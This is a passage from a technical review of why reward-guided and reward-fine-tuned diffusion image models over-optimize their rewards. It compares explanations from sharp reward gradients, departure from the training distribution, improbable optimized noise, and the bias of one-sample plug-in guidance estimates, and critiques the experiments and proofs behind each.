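Finding the true minimum requires a lot of compute, so they take a single step of length $\rho$ down the gradient. For small $\rho$, the reward drops by about $\rho$ times the length of the gradient, so $S_1$ measures how steep the reward is around these images.

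Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, on HPSv2 and tracked sharpness during training. They used two preference models that played no part in the training, PickScore and ImageReward, as proxies for human opinion. As sharpness rose, both scores tended to fall, with correlations of −0.802 for PickScore and −0.669 for ImageReward. These correlations are strong, but many things change together during training. The steepness of the reward around the images may be making them worse, or fine-tuning may be carrying them away from anything the reward model has seen, causing both the steepness and the poor quality.

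An intervention by Kim and Sim is more informative. They replaced the reward with a flattened one, the lowest reward within distance $\rho$, so that narrow peaks no longer score highly. In practice, they nudge the finished image in the direction that lowers the reward fastest and take the gradient at the nudged image. A second version nudges the diffusion model's weights instead of the pixels, and the full method does both. The effect was largest for AlignProp, a fine-tuning method that backpropagates the reward gradient through a randomly chosen number of denoising steps. The scores below are for prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark.

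| Model | HPSv2.1 (optimized) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with flattened reward | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

Plain AlignProp raised the reward it was optimizing but lowered PickScore, which is a mild sign of reward hacking. With the flattened reward, all three scores went up. *Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026), the conference version of the paper, also reports that human raters preferred the visual quality of the flattened versions of other fine-tuned models in roughly 57% to 65% of comparisons. There were only 17 raters, and Kim and Sim themselves treat the result as supporting evidence.

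The theory does not easily explain why the optimized reward rose. If AlignProp had been collecting false reward from narrow peaks, removing those peaks should have lowered its HPSv2.1 score, but the score rose by seven points. Flattening seems to have improved the optimization itself, and better optimization of a decent reward would raise the other two scores as well. Nudging the weights alone also helped slightly more than nudging the pixels alone, with HPSv2.1 scores of 31.56 and 30.98, even though the pixel version is the one that targets adversarial patterns directly.

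Flattening also did not reliably keep the images close to those of the original model, which matters most for off-manifold drift. Kim and Sim measured the FID between the original model's images and the fine-tuned model's. Flattening reduced this distance from 76.36 to 48.70 for ReFL, another fine-tuning method, but increased it slightly for DRTune, a third method, from 88.82 to 92.92.

### What a small gain in FID means

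Kawar and colleagues compared guidance from an ordinary classifier with guidance from a robust one, trained to resist adversarial attacks. The robust classifier improved FID from 2.97 to 2.85, or about 4%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, their best FIDs were 7.58 with the robust classifier, 7.62 with the ordinary one and 7.67 with no guidance. If adversarial gradients did serious damage, the robust classifier should have guided far better than the ordinary one.

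One answer is that the ordinary classifier was already partly protected because it had been trained on noisy images. The diffusion model was also conditioned on class labels, so it relied less on the classifier. Vaeth and colleagues made the missing comparison, testing noise-trained and clean-trained classifiers on a diffusion model without label conditioning, and found a far larger gap. FID was 26.6 with the noise-trained classifier and 126.5 with the clean-trained one. They computed each figure from only 64 generated images, at a guidance strength chosen to suit the noise-trained classifier, but a difference of about 100 points is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

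In this experiment at least, most of that gap came from giving the classifier the wrong kind of input and from unsteady gradients, not from vulnerability to attack. On noisy images the clean-trained classifier was right 26.65% of the time, barely better than guessing among four classes, so its gradients carried little useful information. Vaeth and colleagues then gave it the clean-image estimate instead of the noisy image and steadied its gradients with Adam, a standard optimization method that averages over recent steps. FID fell to 24.3, about level with the noise-trained classifier, even though the network's weights had not changed and it was as easy to attack as before.

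FID has its own limits. It depends on Inception's features, so if Ho and Salimans's suspicion is partly right, the ordinary classifier's 2.97 may make its samples look better than they are, and the true gap may be wider. FID also combines realism and variety in one number, so the robust classifier's lower recall in the main comparison could obscure part of its gain in precision. And it compares whole sets of images. If one sample in a hundred failed as badly as the indigo bird, the mean and covariance of 50,000 images would hardly change, even though the failure would be obvious to someone who had asked for that image.

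FID can detect a shift in most of the images. Guidance with the ordinary classifier lowered FID from 5.91 to 2.97, and classifier-free guidance gives a similar trade-off without any classifier to attack. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that guidance by a noise-trained classifier, at moderate strength, is mainly an attack. That view is more plausible for reward models trained only on clean images, where the gradient pictures support it. The natural test would be to guide one diffusion model with an ordinary preference model and then with an adversarially trained copy, and have people judge the results. Kim and Sim consider such a copy impractical because robust training needs a larger network and more labelled data than human-preference datasets provide.

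## The explanation from departure from the training distribution

A reward model can steer a sampler toward bad images even if its gradients are smooth and no invisible change to an image greatly alters its score. Suppose a very simple model of beauty is trained on ratings of ordinary photographs, and people rated the more saturated ones slightly higher. The model adds the same amount to the score for every extra unit of saturation, which is roughly right for ordinary photographs. But a sampler that follows the model's gradient will keep adding saturation until the picture is a sheet of garish colour, and the score will rise the whole way. The model is wrong about such pictures because its training data contained nothing like them.

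The diffusion model is also unreliable outside its training distribution. Its denoiser learned to clean up noisy versions of its training images, and for anything else its output is an extrapolation. The two models' weaknesses make each other worse, because the denoiser is supposed to pull straying samples back but is least reliable on those that have strayed furthest, where the reward model's score is also least reliable. The sampler doesn't encounter the reward model's errors at random, because following the score leads it towards images that are scored too highly.

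This account also covers rewards that are simple formulas, such as blueness, because the sample can still leave the denoiser's training data even though the formula has none. The account is hard to make precise because the sample may have left the reward model's training data, the range of images that the diffusion model makes for the given prompt, or the manifold of natural images. It can leave any one of these without leaving the others.

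### A gradient that points out of the data

In *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models*, Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024) analyze a case simple enough for proofs. They assume that every data point $x$ in $D$-dimensional space lies on a linear subspace of dimension $d < D$, so that $x = Au$, where the $d$ columns of the matrix $A$ are perpendicular unit vectors. If $D = 3$ and $d = 2$, for example, the data lie on a plane, like a tabletop in a room, while the noise fills the whole room.

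The base score then splits into two parts:

$$\nabla\log p_t(x) = A\,\nabla\log p_t^{\text{sub}}(A^\top x) \;-\; \frac{1}{h(t)}\,(I - AA^\top)\,x,$$

where $p_t^{\text{sub}}$ is the distribution of the noised data within the subspace and $h(t)$ is the variance of the noise. One part moves the sample about parallel to the tabletop. The other pulls it straight towards the tabletop, with a force that grows with its height and with the inverse of the noise variance, so the pull becomes very strong near the end of sampling.

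If we add a reward whose gradient $g$ points straight up, every data point has the same reward, so samples can gain reward only by leaving the data. Naive guidance, as Guo and colleagues call it, multiplies the raw gradient by a factor $b$ that stays above some minimum $b_0$, then adds the result to the base score. They prove that this moves the finished samples off the subspace along $g$ by more than $e^{-5/2}b_0$ on average, or about $0.08\,b_0$.

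The result depends on an assumption about the noise schedule. Write $s$ for the time that remains before sampling ends. The average displacement of a finished sample is

$$g\int_0^T b(s)\;e^{s/2}\exp\!\Big(-\int_0^s \frac{dr}{h(r)}\Big)\,ds,$$

in which the factor after $b(s)$ is the fraction of a push, given with time $s$ remaining, that survives the pull of the later steps. Guo and colleagues set $h(s) = 1 - e^{-\sqrt{s}}$, which keeps the inner integral finite. But the reverse process they write down is the one for $h(s) = 1 - e^{-s}$. Close to the end that is about $s$, the integral of $1/s$ is infinite, and the surviving fraction is zero. On that schedule a perfect sampler brings every sample back to the subspace, however long a bounded raw gradient has been pushing it away. For a displacement to remain, the push must grow as the noise vanishes, or the sampler must take too few steps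 to complete the return, or the learned denoiser must pull less strongly than a perfect one.

The argument for passing the gradient through the denoiser is on firmer ground. On a subspace, the clean-image estimate has the form

$$\hat x_0(x_t) = \frac{h(t)}{\alpha(t)}\,A\,m(A^\top x_t),$$

where $\alpha(t)$ is the factor by which noising has shrunk the data and $m$ is a function within the $d$ dimensions of the subspace. The noisy sample enters only through $A^\top x_t$, its shadow on the tabletop, and the multiplication by $A$ puts the result back on the tabletop. By the chain rule, the guidance is

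$$\nabla_{x_t} f\big(\hat x_0(x_t)\big) = \frac{h(t)}{\alpha(t)}\,A\,(\nabla m)^\top A^\top\,\nabla f(\hat x_0).$$

Here $A^\top$ removes the part of the reward gradient that points off the subspace. This is the simplest form of the covariance filter from Shen and colleagues' proof, since the possible finished samples all have the same height. The result holds for any distribution of data on the subspace. Tang and colleagues give a small example of the same effect. Their data fill the line segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and the reward is the vertical coordinate. A gradient that passes through an ideal sampler is zero at every point of the segment, so optimization makes no progress.

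In a simulation with 64 dimensions and a 16-dimensional subspace, Guo and colleagues trained a denoising network with 14.8 million parameters and measured the ratio of the length of each sample's component outside the subspace to the length of its component inside. Guidance along the raw reward direction gave a much larger ratio than guidance through the denoiser. Because the network was imperfect and the sampler took finite steps, this result is consistent with both the corrected calculation and the original proposition.

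Staying on the subspace is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because the tabletop in this model extends without limit and the data occupy only a patch of it. What holds samples near the patch is a separate effect. For denoisers that are linear functions of their input, and rewards that are concave and smooth, Guo and colleagues prove that repeated rounds of guidance settle, on average, near the maximum of

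$$f(x) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(x-\bar\mu)^\top\bar\Sigma^{-1}(x-\bar\mu)$$

within the subspace, where $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training data and $\lambda$, in this formula, is the strength of the penalty and not the guidance scale. The penalty is heaviest in directions in which the data vary little. When Guo and colleagues also retrained the diffusion model on its own guided samples, this restraint weakened and the samples moved out of the region that the original data had occupied.

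Real images also lie on a curved manifold, so a long enough step in a direction tangent to it leaves it. Guo and colleagues tested guidance through the denoiser on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a reward from an ImageNet network whose last layer they had replaced with random weights. As the reward rose, the images changed from photographs with detailed backgrounds to abstract, stylized pictures. A random reward has no intended meaning, so there is no way to tell whether the sampler hacked it. Stable Diffusion also makes stylized pictures when prompted to, so these images had moved away from photographs but may not have left the range of images the model normally produces.

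### Measured departures and overestimated rewards

How far samples leave the subspace as the demand for reward rises is the subject of a theorem by Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization*. Their main method does not follow a reward gradient. It trains a diffusion model that takes a target reward $a$ as an input, much as a text-to-image model takes a prompt. If the data lie on a subspace and the reward is linear within it, the average distance of the generated samples from the subspace is at most of the order of

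$$\sqrt{t_0 D} \;+\; \sqrt{\angle(V,A)}\;\sqrt{\frac{a^2}{\|\beta^*\|_\Sigma} + d}.$$

The first term arises because the sampler stops a short time $t_0$ before the noise is gone. In the second term, $\angle(V,A)$ measures the mismatch between the true subspace and the one the model has learned, and $\|\beta^*\|_\Sigma$ is the size of the reward's slope, weighted by how much the data vary. For a large target, the limit grows in proportion to $a$, and the mismatch multiplies that growth, so there would be no such growth if the model had learned the subspace exactly. On this account, high targets are harmful only because they magnify errors the model already has.

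An upper limit allows samples to stray but does not prove that they do. In a simulation with the same dimensions as Guo and colleagues' (64 and 16), Li and colleagues raised the target step by step. The true reward at first rose almost in line with the target, then fell as the distance from the subspace became large. The fall came partly from the design, because the true reward included a penalty of five times the squared distance. But the samples also moved away from the training data within the subspace, where that penalty does not apply. In the special case where the model knows how the data vary, the theory predicts that the resulting error grows linearly with the target while $a$ is below $d$, and with its square beyond that.

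They then moved to images and this time used a reward gradient. For most rewards, nobody can compute the true value that the reward model is meant to predict, so they used an ImageNet network with a random output layer as the true reward. By inspection, it seemed to favour colourful natural scenes over dull ones. They labelled the small images of CIFAR-10 with this reward, added a little noise to the labels, trained a second network to predict them, and used that network to guide Stable Diffusion 1.5. They generated 100 images with the prompt "A nice photo" for each of 25 combinations of guidance strength and target reward. As the target rose, the predicted reward also rose, and the gap between it and the true reward widened. The images became more colourful and their quality declined.

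Because the true reward is known, this is unusually direct evidence that a guided sampler can achieve a predicted reward higher than the true one, but it does not show where guidance moved the samples. CIFAR-10 images measure 32 by 32 pixels, so Stable Diffusion's output was unlike the reward network's training data before any guidance began. Adversarial patterns would also widen the gap between the two networks' outputs, since a pattern that raises the second network's output need not raise the first's.

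Nguyen, Blondé and Kalousis (2026), in *Stein Diffusion Guidance*, call the phenomenon reward overestimation. They argue that a reward model learns from finite data and that its signal is reliable only within the support of that data. Their remedy computes a clean estimate for each sample in a batch. It then moves these estimates towards more probable data while pushing them apart from one another, and adds the noise back before applying the reward gradient.

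Their main evidence comes from molecules. They guided a diffusion model towards compounds that should bind to a chosen protein and counted the novel "hits", which had to be unlike the training data, easy to synthesize, drug-like and good at binding according to a docking program. For the protein Jak2, 9.2% of samples were hits with the correction and none were without it. For another protein, 5ht1b, 22.7% were hits with the correction and 0.03% without it. Without the correction, the reward model's estimates for Jak2 became highly unreliable, and the molecules were less drug-like and harder to make. The base scores also shrank towards zero. In the subspace model, a correct score grows as a sample moves away from the data and pulls it back, so a score that shrinks to zero there cannot correct the drift.

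However, Nguyen and colleagues deliberately weakened the base score so that these samples would reach regions where data are sparse. Their correction also better approximates the distribution of finished samples, so its success fits the explanation from the sampler's approximations equally well. On images, where they left the base score at full strength, the results are mixed. The correction improved FID from 87.2 to 70.0 for deblurring and from 92.0 to 68.9 for enlarging small images. For guidance towards a class label, the closest of their tasks to ordinary reward guidance, it raised accuracy from 48.2% to 54.0% but worsened FID from 89.5 to 105.4.

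### Noise that chance would not produce

Guidance alters the denoising steps, so it is unsurprising that guided samples can fall outside the model's distribution. Noise optimization leaves those steps unchanged. It treats the whole sampling program as a function $M$ that turns noise $z$ into an image, and raises the reward $r(M(z))$ by gradient ascent on $z$. Tang and colleagues used a 50-step sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, and they optimized all of that noise along with the starting noise. Every resulting image is an output of the frozen model, run as designed, so one might expect it to stay within the model's distribution.

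Reward guidance can move samples outside the training distribution. Tang and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on points spread evenly over a ring with an inner radius of 0.8 and an outer radius of 1.2. They then rewarded samples for being close to the point (1.4, 1.4), which lies well outside the ring. After 1,000 gradient steps, every sample had left the ring.

Tang and colleagues' explanation is that the optimized noise no longer resembles the noise the model was trained on. Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts from a vector of 16,384 random Gaussian numbers. The all-zero vector has the highest probability density, but so little of the space lies near it that a random draw practically never comes close. The Euclidean length of a random draw is nearly always between 125 and 131. When Tang and colleagues gave the model the all-zero vector with the prompt "black duck", the output showed nothing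 recognizable. They also built a vector of typical length by drawing a quarter of the numbers and repeating them four times, and the image was again poor.

To detect such noise, they cut a vector of $n$ numbers into $m$ blocks $z_1,\dots,z_m$ of $k$ numbers each and compute

$$M_1 = \Big\|\frac1m\sum_i z_i\Big\|, \qquad M_2 = \Big\|\frac1m\sum_i z_i z_i^\top - I\Big\|.$$

For real Gaussian noise, the average block should be close to zero and the covariance of the blocks close to the identity matrix, so both quantities should be small. Two standard inequalities limit the probability that chance alone would make them as large as they are:

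$$p_1 = \min\Big\{2e^{-mM_1^2/(2k)},\,1\Big\}, \qquad p_2 = \min\Big\{2e^{-\frac m2\left(\max\{\sqrt{1+M_2}-1-\sqrt{k/m},\,0\}\right)^2},\,1\Big\}.$$

(Tang and colleagues print "max" where the outer "min" should be, which would make both limits at least 1 for every input.) Gaussian noise is still Gaussian after shuffling, so they repeat the calculation for 100 random orderings and take the smallest value of either limit as the indicator $P(z)$. Because $P(z)$ is the smallest of many limits, it indicates how suspicious the noise is but is not a probability.

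With $n = 16{,}384$ and their usual choice of $k = 2$, the all-zero vector passes the check on the mean perfectly, but $M_2 = 1$ and $p_2$ is below $10^{-280}$. The check on the mean is also sensitive, since $p_1$ drops to about 0.00007 if an optimizer adds 0.05 to every number in a vector with mean zero. $P(z)$ was near zero for the samples that had left the ring and high for those that had stayed on it.

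### The black duck

For their main test on images, Tang and colleagues chose rewards that contradict the prompt. The brightness reward is the average value of all the pixels, and they paired it with prompts for a black animal. The darkness reward is its negative, which they paired with prompts for a white animal. When they optimized for brightness using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the prompt "black duck", $P(z)$ had fallen almost to zero and the duck looked blue after about 20 steps, and the duck was white after 50.

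Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 random seeds and a penalty on improbable noise, computed from the logarithms of $p_1$ and $p_2$. The penalty slightly slowed the rise in reward. It also kept the images closer to the prompt, as measured by CLIP and a second image–text matching model. Among pairs of images with almost the same reward, a black rabbit and a white chicken were more likely to keep their colours when the optimizer used the penalty. Because the experiment intervened on the noise rather than only observing it, this is fair evidence that improbable noise contributes to the images' drift from the prompt.

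Some rewards move the noise less far out of distribution. When the researchers optimized the LAION Aesthetic Score for the prompt "black duck", $P(z)$ fell much less, which they attributed to images that look out of place getting lower aesthetic scores. The penalty made little difference to how fast this score rose, but it stopped two other preference scores from falling.

### Whether ordinary noise keeps images ordinary

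Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, reply that a restriction on the noise is not enough. They show pairs of markedly different images that grew from almost the same starting noise under the same prompt, and state as a proposition that closeness in noise does not imply closeness in the distribution of images. The proof uses a toy chain, $x_{t-1} = \theta x_t + \epsilon_t$, with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ added at each of $T$ steps. For two starting values $z_1$ and $z_2$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting distributions is

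$$\frac{\theta^{2T}(\theta^2-1)}{2\sigma^2(\theta^{2T}-1)}\,(z_1-z_2)^2,$$

and the multiplier can be as large as one likes if $\theta$ is large.

For any fixed $\theta$, though, the divergence is proportional to the squared distance, so noise that is close enough always gives distributions that are close. With $\theta = 1.1$, $\sigma = 1$ and a long chain, the multiplier is about 0.1. The proof shows that no single multiplier works for all models, but it does not establish how sensitive a real model is.

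The proposition also fails as an objection to Tang and colleagues' penalty, because the penalty only requires the optimized noise to look like some Gaussian draw, not to stay near the original one. Two independent draws of 16,384 numbers are typically about 181 units apart, further than either is from zero, and both pass the penalty's test. A better objection is that the test is easy to pass. It checks averages and covariances, but the optimizer controls more than 800,000 numbers in a 50-step run and can arrange them in many ways that keep those statistics close to what Gaussian noise would give.

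Zhai and colleagues' experiments support this, since the version of noise optimization they compare against normally includes the penalty. With the prompt "generate an image of a fly" and the Aesthetic Score as the reward, it produced a high-scoring image with no fly in it. With the darkness reward and a white cat in the prompt, it produced an almost completely black image with no cat. With a reward for small JPEG files and the prompt "a blue pig", it produced a nearly blank picture.

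MIRA, their own method, adds a penalty on the image side. It starts from the divergence between the distribution of images given the optimized noise $z$ and the distribution given the original noise $z_0$. Nobody can compute that for real images, so MIRA substitutes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \sigma_t^2\big(\|s(x_t\mid z_0)\|^2 - \|s(x_t\mid z)\|^2\big)\Big],$$

where $s$ is the base score and $\sigma_t$ comes from the noise schedule. They present this as an upper limit on the divergence. It is an odd measure of distance. It equals zero for any two sampling runs whose scores have the same total size, whatever the images look like, and it can turn negative, which a Kullback–Leibler divergence cannot. (Zhai and colleagues attribute the small negative values in their plots to sampling error.) In their measurements over 45 animal prompts, it stayed near zero for MIRA and grew steadily for noise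 optimization. But MIRA's loss function contains this very quantity, so a low value is what anyone would expect of it.

CMMD, an independent measure, gives better evidence. It compares two sets of images through their CLIP features, and lower values mean the sets are more alike. Zhai and colleagues generated 900 reference images with plain Stable Diffusion 1.5, 20 for each animal. Measured against this reference set, MIRA's images had a CMMD of 0.063, and the images from noise optimization had a CMMD of 0.281.

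That comparison has to account for how much reward each method gained. The average rewards over the animal prompts were as follows (higher is better in every column).

| Method | Aesthetic Score | Brightness | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.367 | −0.123 | 0.087 |
| Best of 50 random images | 6.111 | 0.105 | 0.353 |
| MIRA | 5.646 | 0.805 | 0.894 |
| Noise optimization | 9.044 | 0.945 | 1.044 |

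On the Aesthetic Score, MIRA gained 0.28 points and noise optimization gained 3.68. Drawing 50 images at random and keeping the best gained 0.74, in about a third of MIRA's time. A method that barely raises the reward will stay near where it began, and stopping noise optimization early might have had the same effect. The brightness and darkness rewards allow a fairer comparison, because MIRA achieved more than four fifths of noise optimization's gain on them. GPT-4o, acting as judge, still preferred MIRA's images for 78% of the animal prompts under the brightness reward and 64% under the darkness reward.

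### What people preferred

Zhai and colleagues also ran a study with 100 anonymous volunteers and 50 images. The volunteers saw a prompt and two pictures, and said which they would rather receive, weighing faithfulness to the prompt against looks as they saw fit. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the Aesthetic Score, they preferred MIRA to noise optimization 80.30% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The noise optimization images had scored more than three points higher on a ten-point scale, which makes this the strongest single result for the view that very high scores come with worse pictures.

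It is weaker evidence about MIRA's penalty in particular, because the reward differs. In a separate study that used the larger model SDXL and HPSv2 as the reward, the preference shrank to 55.75%. The two studies used different models, rewards and prompts, so any of these differences could explain the drop.

GPT-4o's judgements were broadly consistent with the volunteers'. With the Aesthetic Score as the reward, it preferred noise optimization's images to the untouched model's for only 42% of prompts, compared with 60% for MIRA's images. However, it had instructions to avoid overly vibrant colours, extreme sharpening and oversaturated pictures, which partly determined the result.

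DAS is a sampling method that carries eight candidate images forward together and selects among them by reward. With the same running time per prompt, MIRA beat DAS on only 17 of 45 prompts (37.78%) under the Aesthetic Score, although it won 80% under brightness and 78% under darkness. Zhai and colleagues conclude that direct control of the image distribution is the key to preventing reward hacking, but DAS, which has no penalty like MIRA's, did better on the only reward in this comparison based on people's ratings.

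### Off the prompt or off the manifold

When the duck turned white, the image left the range that the model produces for "black duck" but stayed on the manifold of natural images. The measures that Tang and colleagues used can't distinguish leaving that range from leaving the manifold, because a score for how well an image matches its prompt falls both for a good picture of the wrong thing and for static.

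The near-zero value of $P(z)$ doesn't show that the white duck is outside the data either. With the prompt "black duck", ordinary noise almost always leads to black ducks, so the noise behind a white one must be unusual. Unusual noise gave outputs outside the data on the ring and for the all-zero vector, but for the duck it gave a natural picture that was improbable under the prompt.

A defender of the explanation can answer that the prompt's own distribution is the right standard, because guidance is meant to sample that distribution tilted by the reward, and the user asked for a black duck. That is a reasonable complaint about the result, but it gives up the proposed cause, since the duck can turn white without the reward or the denoiser being unreliable. The brightness formula correctly scores the picture as brighter, and the denoiser can draw white ducks. If the model produces white ducks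 for this prompt even very rarely, exact tilting with a large enough guidance scale will favor them.

Some images also depart from what the base model usually produces without being any worse. With the penalty on improbable noise switched on, Tang and colleagues generated animals against purely black or purely white backgrounds. They present this as a success, and note that other researchers had been unable to get such backgrounds from the base model through prompting alone. If the manifold is the region where the base model puts nearly all its probability, these pictures lie off it, even though a photographer could produce similar ones in a studio.

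Sorted by what is known about each output, the main cases come out like this:

| Reward and task | Outcome | Off the natural data? |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to a point outside the ring | Every sample left the ring | Yes, the support is known |
| Raw reward direction, 64-dimensional data | Large off-subspace part | Yes, measured directly |
| Brightness, "black duck" | White duck | No |
| Aesthetic Score, "fly" | No fly, unnatural look | Probably |
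| Darkness, white cat | Almost entirely black | Borderline |
| Small JPEG file, "blue pig" | Nearly blank | Borderline |

The only certain cases of departure from the training distribution are toy problems, where the researchers chose the data and so know the limits of its distribution. The black and blank pictures are borderline because a photograph taken in a dark room, or of a white wall, looks much the same. They are failures mainly because the subject has disappeared. The fly is the best candidate among the real images, since Zhai and colleagues describe it as unrealistic as well as wrong. However, it is the only one of the four whose reward is a trained network, so a fragile gradient could also have produced it.

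CMMD does not help distinguish images with the wrong content from images that look unnatural. It compares CLIP features, which respond strongly to what a picture shows, so a set of flawless photographs of the wrong animals would still register as a large drift. The volunteers in the preference study could have made the distinction by eye, but the question they answered combined faithfulness to the prompt with appearance. If they had seen the pictures without the prompts and judged whether each could be a real photograph, their answers would have separated a realistic white duck from an unnatural one.

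## The explanation from the sampler's approximations

Both explanations so far attribute the drift to a trained network, either the reward model or the denoiser. In June 2026, Dandapanthula and Boffi used neither and still obtained samples that over-optimized the reward. Their reward was a quadratic formula with a single peak, and their base model was a Gaussian distribution, whose score has an exact formula. They attribute the over-optimization to a shortcut in most practical samplers, which use one or a few samples in place of an average over all the finished images that a noisy image could become.

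### The exact guidance term

That average is the Doob h-function, which takes its name from the probabilist Joseph Doob:

$$h_t(x_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r(x_0)} \mid x_t\big].$$

To compute it, one would let the unguided model finish the noisy image $x_t$ a great many times with fresh noise, multiply each finished image's reward by $\lambda$, exponentiate, and average the results. A sampler that adds $\nabla\log h_t$ to the base score samples the reward-tilted distribution exactly. To see why, let $q(x_t \mid x_0)$ be the probability density with which noising turns $x_0$ into $x_t$. Noising the tilted distribution then gives, up to a constant,

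$$\int p(x_0)\,e^{\lambda r(x_0)}\,q(x_t \mid x_0)\,dx_0 = p_t(x_t)\,h_t(x_t),$$

and the gradient of the logarithm of this product is the base score plus $\nabla\log h_t$.

The exponential gives great weight to rare, high-reward outcomes. Suppose a noisy image has a 99% chance of finishing with a reward of 0 and a 1% chance of finishing with a reward of 10. Its average reward is 0.1. At $\lambda = 1$, $h_t$ is about 221, nearly all of it from the rare outcome, and its logarithm is about 5.4.

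### One sample in place of the average

The plug-in estimate draws $k$ of the possible finished images at random and averages over those:

$$\hat h_t(x_t) = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k e^{\lambda r(x_0^{(i)})}.$$

Each draw requires extra runs of a large network, so $k$ is usually small. With $k = 1$ the logarithm undoes the exponential, and the guidance is simply $\lambda$ times the gradient of one sampled image's reward. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the randomness of the draws averages out as the sampler's steps become finer. What remains, for one sample, is $\lambda\nabla\mathbb{E}[r(x_0) \mid x_t]$. The sampler therefore follows the average reward, which is 0.1 in the example, instead of the exact quantity, which is 5.4. The two are related by

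$$\frac1\lambda\log h_t(x_t) = \mathbb{E}[r(x_0) \mid x_t] + \frac\lambda2\,\mathrm{Var}[r(x_0) \mid x_t] + \cdots,$$

so they agree when $\lambda$ is small and separate as it grows. *VaLoP* (2026), which presents a guidance method based on the average reward, makes the same approximation and attributes it to a whole line of earlier methods.

Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS) evaluates the reward once, at the clean-image estimate. *Calibrated Test-Time Guidance for Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives the formulas for DPS and Loss Guided Diffusion, which averages over several Gaussian copies of the estimate. DPS moves the average inside the likelihood, and the resulting error is called the Jensen gap. *DAISI* (2025) notes that DPS still works well in many inverse problems, such as recovering a sharp picture from a blurred one, so the bias is not always harmful.

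In *Steepest Guidance*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) accept that the plug-in estimate of the exact term is biased. But they deliberately follow the gradient of the average reward, $\lambda\nabla\mathbb{E}[r(x_0) \mid x_t]$, because this direction raises the expected reward fastest at each moment. The one-sample plug-in estimate gives the same direction on average. Whether its bias counts as an error therefore depends on whether the aim is to sample the tilted distribution or to raise the reward.

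### A Gaussian worked through

Let the finished image be a single number $z$, drawn by the base model from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, and let the reward be $-(z-a)^2$, which peaks at $a$. The exact tilted density is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{(z-\mu)^2}{2v} - \lambda(z-a)^2\Big),$$

which is another Gaussian. With $x = \lambda v$, its mean lies a fraction $2x/(1+2x)$ of the way from $\mu$ to $a$, and it keeps a share $1/(1+2x)$ of the original variance. For the one-sample version, Dandapanthula and Boffi solve the sampler's equations and find

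$$\text{fraction of the way} = \sqrt{\pi x}\;e^{-x}\,\mathrm{erfi}(\sqrt x), \qquad \text{share of variance} = e^{-2x},$$

where $\mathrm{erfi}(y) = \frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^y e^{s^2}ds$. DPS gives the same result here, because the spread of the possible finished values does not depend on the noisy one.

| $x$ | Mean, exact | Mean, one sample | Variance left, exact | Variance left, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
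| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 83% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 50% | 37% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 33% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 20% | 1.8% |

At $x = 1$, exact tilting moves the mean two thirds of the way to the peak and leaves a third of the variance. The one-sample version moves the mean past the peak and leaves less than a seventh of the variance. Its mean begins to overshoot at $x \approx 0.85$ and never goes much further past the peak than in the last row, but its variance keeps shrinking exponentially as $x$ grows.

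The excess comes from the early steps. If $v_t$ is the variance of the finished values still possible at step $t$, the one-sample push is $1 + 2\lambda v_t$ times the exact one. At the start $v_t = v$, so for $x = 1$ the sampler's push is three times the exact one. By the end $v_t$ is close to zero and the two agree. Reward damping, the remedy that Dandapanthula and Boffi propose, lowers $\lambda$ in the early steps to cancel this factor. The variance term in the expansion above, which the sampler omits, would have weakened the push because the possible rewards vary more when the sample is further from the peak.

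Samples go past the peak because the average of the possible finished values lies closer to $\mu$ than the value that a deterministic sampler will reach. When that average is exactly on the peak, the push is zero, but the sample is already on course to pass it. Pushing too hard therefore does not explain the overshoot by itself. *How to Guide Your Flow* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the reward at the point where the unguided deterministic sampler would finish. In the Gaussian case, this method never overshoots the peak, but it still leaves a variance of only $v\,e^{-2\pi\lambda\sqrt v}$, so the loss of variety does not depend on the overshoot.

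One of Dandapanthula and Boffi's simulations shows how far this can move a sample from the base distribution. They set $v = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 3$, with the peak 2.5 units from the base mean. By their formulas, the exact tilted mean is 1.9 units from the base mean and the one-sample mean is 3.1 units from it. The base model would produce a value at least as far out as the exact tilted mean about once in 250 draws, and one at least as far out as the one-sample mean about once in 140,000. The base model would therefore hardly ever produce a typical guided sample, although every sample is still within the support because a Gaussian has no edge.

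Image models show a similar loss of variety. *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2025) drew 50 samples from DPS and 50 from StableSR, a diffusion model trained to add detail to low-resolution images. The average standard deviation per pixel was 0.0453 for DPS and 0.3939 for StableSR. This nearly ninefold gap is in the direction that the Gaussian formulas predict, but plug-in bias may not explain all of it, because the models and their training differ.

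### How much extra samples help

The plug-in estimate converges to the exact term as the number of samples $k$ grows, but Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that in the Gaussian case drawing more samples helps only slowly. The outputs of the $k$-sample version can be matched one to one with those of the one-sample version so that no pair is further apart than a constant times $\sqrt{\log k}$. Doubling that bound requires raising $k$ to the fourth power, for example from 8 to 4,096. They conclude that correcting the bias would take exponentially many samples.

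That conclusion is strongest for the rarest samples, because the theorem measures the worst pair. The exact tilted distribution has wider tails than the one-sample version, so no finite limit on the worst pair could close the gap completely. Typical samples may need far fewer draws. Dandapanthula and Boffi used 1,000 draws as a stand-in for the exact answer in a two-dimensional test with a two-peaked reward, where they had no formula for the h-function.

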